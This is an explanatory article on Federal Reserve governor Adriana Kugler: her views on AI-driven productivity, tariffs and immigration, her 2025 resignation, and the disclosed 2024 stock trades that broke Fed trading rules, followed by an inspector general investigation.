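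In her July 2024 speech, Kugler discussed AI as a measurement problem, worrying that official statistics, many of which date back decades, would be slow to capture its spread. She praised a Census Bureau survey of businesses as the best source on how many firms were using AI. In *Latinos, Entrepreneurs, and the U.S. Economy* (March 2025), she cited a survey in which Latino-owned businesses were ahead of others in adopting it.

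Kugler's wording was a little firmer in Dublin. In *Economic Outlook* (2025), she looked back on her recent speeches and said that technologies such as AI, along with new firms, had boosted productivity over the past few years. She dropped her earlier "may" without offering new evidence. Two of her fellow governors devoted whole speeches to AI that year, Cook in *AI* (2025) and Michael Barr in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025).

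### Tariffs and the later evidence

Kugler had warned in Detroit that negative supply shocks could undo the progress on inflation. In Dublin she said that the Trump administration's tariffs would act mainly as a negative supply shock, raising prices and reducing economic activity. She said they could also hurt productivity, because firms facing higher costs and weaker demand might invest less and use a less efficient mix of inputs, and inefficient domestic producers might gain market share. Her sources for this included two of her own studies of Colombia.

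A shock of this kind brings the Fed's two goals into conflict, and Kugler put inflation first. In June 2025 she told an audience in New York that the effect on prices would come before any effect on jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Kugler Says Her Main Focus Now Is Inflation* (2025).

A tariff might raise prices only once, and in that case the Fed could reasonably wait for the effect to pass. Kugler doubted that it would be so brief. In her prepared remarks that day, *The Economic Outlook and Appropriate Monetary Policy* (2025), she described three ways it could last:

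- People who expect higher inflation in the short run make it easier for businesses to raise prices.
- Firms may use the tariffs as an opportunity to charge more for goods that the tariffs don't affect.
- Lower productivity may push up costs.

So far she had only anecdotal evidence, and only for the opportunistic pricing. There was better evidence that tariffs were raising prices, since Fed economists had estimated that a 20-point increase in tariffs on Chinese goods early in the year had already added 0.2 percent to core prices.

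On July 17 she said rates should stay where they were "for some time". Bowman and another governor, Christopher Waller, voted for a cut at the end of the month. The committee began cutting in September, after Kugler had left, and made two more cuts by the end of the year.

By then the surge in immigration had reversed. Kugler said in June that arrivals were well below the previous year's level, and in July that the faster population growth had ended. She warned that the drop in immigration could raise inflation by the end of the year in industries that rely on immigrant workers, such as farming and construction, but said she had seen little effect on wages so far.

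The job figures gave her account some support. Private employers added only 74,000 jobs in June 2025, yet unemployment stayed in the narrow range it had been in for more than a year. When fewer workers arrive, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. But weaker demand for workers could produce the same figures if some people who couldn't find jobs gave up looking.

Her optimism about productivity has held up so far. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) described productivity growth and business investment as strong. However, strong productivity growth had not been enough to bring inflation down to the 2 percent target. The Fed's description also doesn't show whether the growth came from new firms, AI or something else.

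Kugler had said in Miami that faster productivity growth would help the Fed keep unemployment low. By February 2026, Cook was less sure. She said AI could keep the economy growing in a "productivity boom" while unemployment rose, and warned that the Fed might be unable to do much about those job losses (Curran, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*, 2026).

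## The resignation and the trading disclosures

Kugler was still arguing for steady interest rates on July 17, 2025. Two weeks later she announced her resignation, and she left the Fed on August 8, almost six months before her term was due to end on January 31, 2026. On November 15 the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees federal officials' financial disclosures, published her final report. It listed stock purchases of a kind the Fed forbids its senior officials and their spouses to make.

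### The Fed's trading rules

The rules grew out of a scandal in 2021. Eric Rosengren and Robert Kaplan, the presidents of the Boston and Dallas Fed banks, left that fall after disclosures showed that they had traded actively in 2020 while helping to set interest rates. The Federal Open Market Committee's *FOMC Policy on Investment and Trading for Committee Participants* (2022) tightened the restrictions on governors, bank presidents and senior staff, and on their spouses and minor children. The version that the committee reaffirmed in January 2026 has four main requirements:

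- They may not buy individual stocks, or funds that concentrate on one industry. They may keep stocks they already own.
- They must hold a security for at least a year before selling it.
- They must give 45 days' notice of any purchase or sale and get approval for it.
- They may not trade in the blackout around each FOMC meeting, which runs from the second Saturday before the meeting to the end of the day after it.

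The policy that the Federal Reserve (2022) announced in February 2022 already included the one-year holding period and the 45-day notice, and the blackout predates that policy.

Some of these rules depend more than others on what an official knows about a spouse's trades. The ban on buying stocks applies directly to the spouse, so a purchase breaks it even if the official did not know about it. Under the blackout rule, officials may not "knowingly" trade and are to make every effort to ensure that their spouses comply.

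### The first disclosures

Derby (2024) reported in *Fed governor divesting stock bought by spouse in violation of trading rules* that Kugler had disclosed four stock purchases by her husband in a filing dated October 24, 2024. According to Banking Dive, he bought Apple shares three times in July and shares in the restaurant chain Cava once in September. Each purchase was worth between $1,001 and $15,000.

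Kugler said her husband had made the purchases without her knowledge and had not intended to break any rules. She said she told ethics officials as soon as she found out, and then began selling the shares at their direction. A Fed spokesperson confirmed to Derby that she had alerted the ethics office and followed its instructions.

A further filing in January 2025 recorded the sale of the shares, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Former Fed Governor Kugler's exit came amid forbidden trading activity*. The Fed's ethics official deemed her in compliance after the sale, Bloomberg's Omeokwe (2025) reported in *Ex-Fed Governor Kugler quit after more trading violations*. Kugler had also received extra ethics training, which a Fed official dated to October 2024, according to Ebanks (2025) in *Former Fed official Adriana Kugler violated trading rules, disclosure report shows*.

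### The waiver request and the resignation

Kugler missed the FOMC meeting of July 29 and 30, 2025, which the Fed attributed to a "personal matter" (Bloomberg Law, *Fed Governor Kugler to Resign, Opening Spot for a Trump Pick*). On August 1 she wrote to President Donald Trump to resign. Kugler (2025) called the job the honor of a lifetime and said she had done it "with integrity", but gave no reason for leaving. The Federal Reserve's *Adriana D. Kugler submits resignation* (2025) gave no reason either. It said she would return to Georgetown and included a statement from the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, thanking her for her service.

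Everything else about her departure comes from one or more unnamed Fed officials. By that account, Kugler asked before the July meeting for a waiver to deal with financial holdings that the rules did not permit. The waiver would have let her trade during the blackout and without the usual clearance, but Powell refused.

The rules help explain why she would have needed a waiver. By the policy's formula, the July blackout ran from July 19 to July 31. Officials must give 45 days' notice even to sell a holding to comply with the policy, and they can't give notice during a blackout. If she applied only days before the meeting, as Banking Dive reported, the ordinary procedure would have kept her from selling until at least mid-September. To get a waiver, an official must show "unusual and exigent circumstances". Under the 2026 text, the Board's designated ethics official decides whether to grant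 one, and the news reports don't explain why the decision was Powell's.

It is also unclear what she wanted to sell. Omeokwe could not establish which holdings were involved, while The Standard linked the request to rule-breaking by her husband. Bloomberg, Reuters, CNN and Axios all attributed the refusal to a Fed official, but they may have spoken to the same person, so the number of reports adds little evidence. The timing makes it plausible that the refusal led to her resignation, but Kugler declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither her letter nor the Fed's announcement mentions a waiver.

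### The trades in the final report

Kugler signed her final disclosure on September 11, 2025, about a month after leaving the Fed. Her *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Kugler, 2025) lists four purchases and nine sales of individual stocks during 2024. Nine of these thirteen trades took place between March and May. The Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* lists public-speaking blackouts that spring for March 9–21 and April 20–May 2, and the trading blackout covers the same dates.

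| Date in 2024 | Trade | Value | In a blackout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 12 | Palo Alto Networks, sale | $50,001–$100,000 | Yes |
| March 13 | Cava, purchase | $1,001–$15,000 | Yes |
| March 22 | Southwest Airlines, purchase | $1,001–$15,000 | No |
| April 3 | Apple, sale | $100,001–$250,000 | No |
| April 5 | Cava, sale | $1,001–$15,000 | No |
| April 17 | Southwest Airlines, purchase | $1,001–$15,000 | No |
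| April 23 | Cava, purchase | $1,001–$15,000 | Yes |
| April 29 | Southwest Airlines, sale | $15,001–$50,000 | Yes |
| May 15 | Cava, sale | $1,001–$15,000 | No |

The Cava trades are the clearest case. The March 13 purchase was of an individual stock and fell within the blackout, six days before the FOMC met on March 19 and 20. The April 5 sale came after 23 days, but the rule requires a one-year holding period. The policy exempts sales of "impermissible investments" from that requirement, presumably so that people can sell what they should not own. But it is hard to see the April sale as that kind of correction, because another purchase of Cava followed on April 23 and another sale 22 days later.

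The Southwest sale on April 29 also fell in the blackout, the day before a two-day meeting began. Some of those shares had been held since at least the end of 2023, according to *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Kugler, 2024), and the rules would have let the family sell them at a permitted time with approval. The final report shows no other Southwest sale and no significant holding left, so the April 29 sale must also have included the shares bought on March 22 and April 17, after only 38 and 12 days.

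The largest stock trade was a sale of Apple shares on April 3, outside the blackout. The Associated Press's Veiga (2025), in *Now that she's retired from the Fed*, and Banking Dive both mistakenly called it a purchase. A purchase of that size would have been a far more serious breach than anything else on the list. Kugler listed the trade as a sale, and her other figures are consistent with that. She had reported Apple shares in the same value range at the end of 2023, and her final report shows a capital gain and almost no Apple stock left. Selling shares bought long before is allowed with notice and approval, but the public report doesn't show whether she gave notice or received approval.

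The blackout also covers mutual funds, which officials may buy at other times. Kugler listed three fund trades dated March 19, the first day of the meeting, and another dated March 21. Two fund purchases on December 12 also fell in a blackout, but she labeled them automatic dividend reinvestments. The policy lets a broker carry out an order placed before the blackout began.

The four stock purchases in the final report are separate from the four she disclosed in October 2024, making eight forbidden purchases in a year, worth between about $8,000 and $120,000 in total. Neither filing lists a forbidden purchase made after the ethics training that October. Omeokwe described the trades in the final report as previously undisclosed. Governors must report trades within 45 days, so the spring trades were more than a year late if no earlier report included them.

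In an endnote, Kugler said that her husband had carried out "certain trading activity" without her knowledge and had not intended to violate any rules. She attached the note to the first trade on the list, a sale of shares in the 3D-printing company Materialise on January 2, 2024, and did not say which other trades it covered. She also did not say when she learned of the spring trades. Even if her husband made all the stock purchases, they broke the ban, but her responsibility for the blackout trades would then depend on what she had done to make sure he followed the rules.

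Breaking these rules is also different from trading on confidential information. The news reports on the filing contain no accusation that Kugler or her husband did the latter.

### The refusals to certify and the investigation

The standard disclosure form includes a printed statement that the filer is complying with the law, which counts as an ethics official's conclusion only once an official signs beneath it. Sean Croston signed Kugler's report for 2023 for the Fed and Megan Granahan signed it for OGE, but nobody signed her final report. Croston wrote on October 10, 2025 that the Fed's ethics officials declined to certify it, and Granahan declined for OGE on November 14, the day before it was published.

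The printed sentence therefore does not clear Kugler. The officials declined to vouch for the report but did not rule on any trade in it, so their refusals are not a finding of wrongdoing either. The statement that the listed transactions explicitly violated Fed policy came from the unnamed official who spoke to Ebanks.

Croston added that "earlier this year" his office had referred matters related to the disclosure to the Fed's inspector general, who investigates conduct inside the Board. A spokesperson for the inspector general's office confirmed the referral and said, "We have opened an investigation", but would not comment further until it closed.

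Reports differ on when the referral happened. According to The Standard, a Fed spokesperson dated it to January 2025, which fits Croston's note and the inspector general's statement. Ebanks dated a referral to before the training in October 2024. There could have been two referrals, but no other report mentions an earlier one, and CNN's account may have conflated the training with the later referral. Banking Dive reported that the referral went to OGE, but Croston's note contradicts this.

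January is the best-supported date for the ethics office's referral, about eight months before Kugler filed the report. Officials already had some concern by then, but it is not public whether they knew about the spring trades or only the purchases she had disclosed. It is also unclear whether the investigation began before she resigned.

As of early December 2026, no news organization appears to have reported an outcome. Such investigations can be slow. In early 2024, more than two years after Rosengren and Kaplan left, the inspector general cleared them of legal wrongdoing but criticized them for undermining public confidence. In September 2024 the same office found that Raphael Bostic, president of the Atlanta Fed, had broken the trading rules, but found no evidence that he had used confidential information.

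Members of both parties in Congress criticized the Fed. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said the Fed still lacked the necessary guardrails, Banking Dive reported. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for legislation to make the Fed more accountable.

### Her successor and her return to Georgetown

Kugler's resignation gave Trump a Board seat to fill before her term was due to expire at the end of January 2026. He was pressing the Fed to cut interest rates sharply and told reporters he was "very happy" to have an open seat. Reuters (2025) noted that the vacancy could also change the timetable for replacing Powell, whose term as chair was to end in May 2026. The chair must be a member of the Board, so a vacancy lets a president bring in a candidate from outside.

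Trump chose Stephen Miran, one of his White House economic advisers, to replace Kugler, and the Senate confirmed him in September. Miran took unpaid leave from the White House instead of resigning, which raised doubts about his independence. He could stay at the Fed until at least January, according to Axios' *Key Fed official was under investigation over stock trades, filing shows*.

The change gave Trump an ally with a vote several months early, but the immediate effect on interest rates was small. Miran dissented at both of his first two meetings because he wanted larger cuts. Given her views in July, Kugler might have resisted the cuts that began in September, but her vote would not have stopped them.

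Kugler returned to her professorship at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy in the fall of 2025, as The Hoya had reported she would (*Federal Reserve governor will return to McCourt professorship after stepping down early*). The American Society of Hispanic Economists gave her an award the same year.
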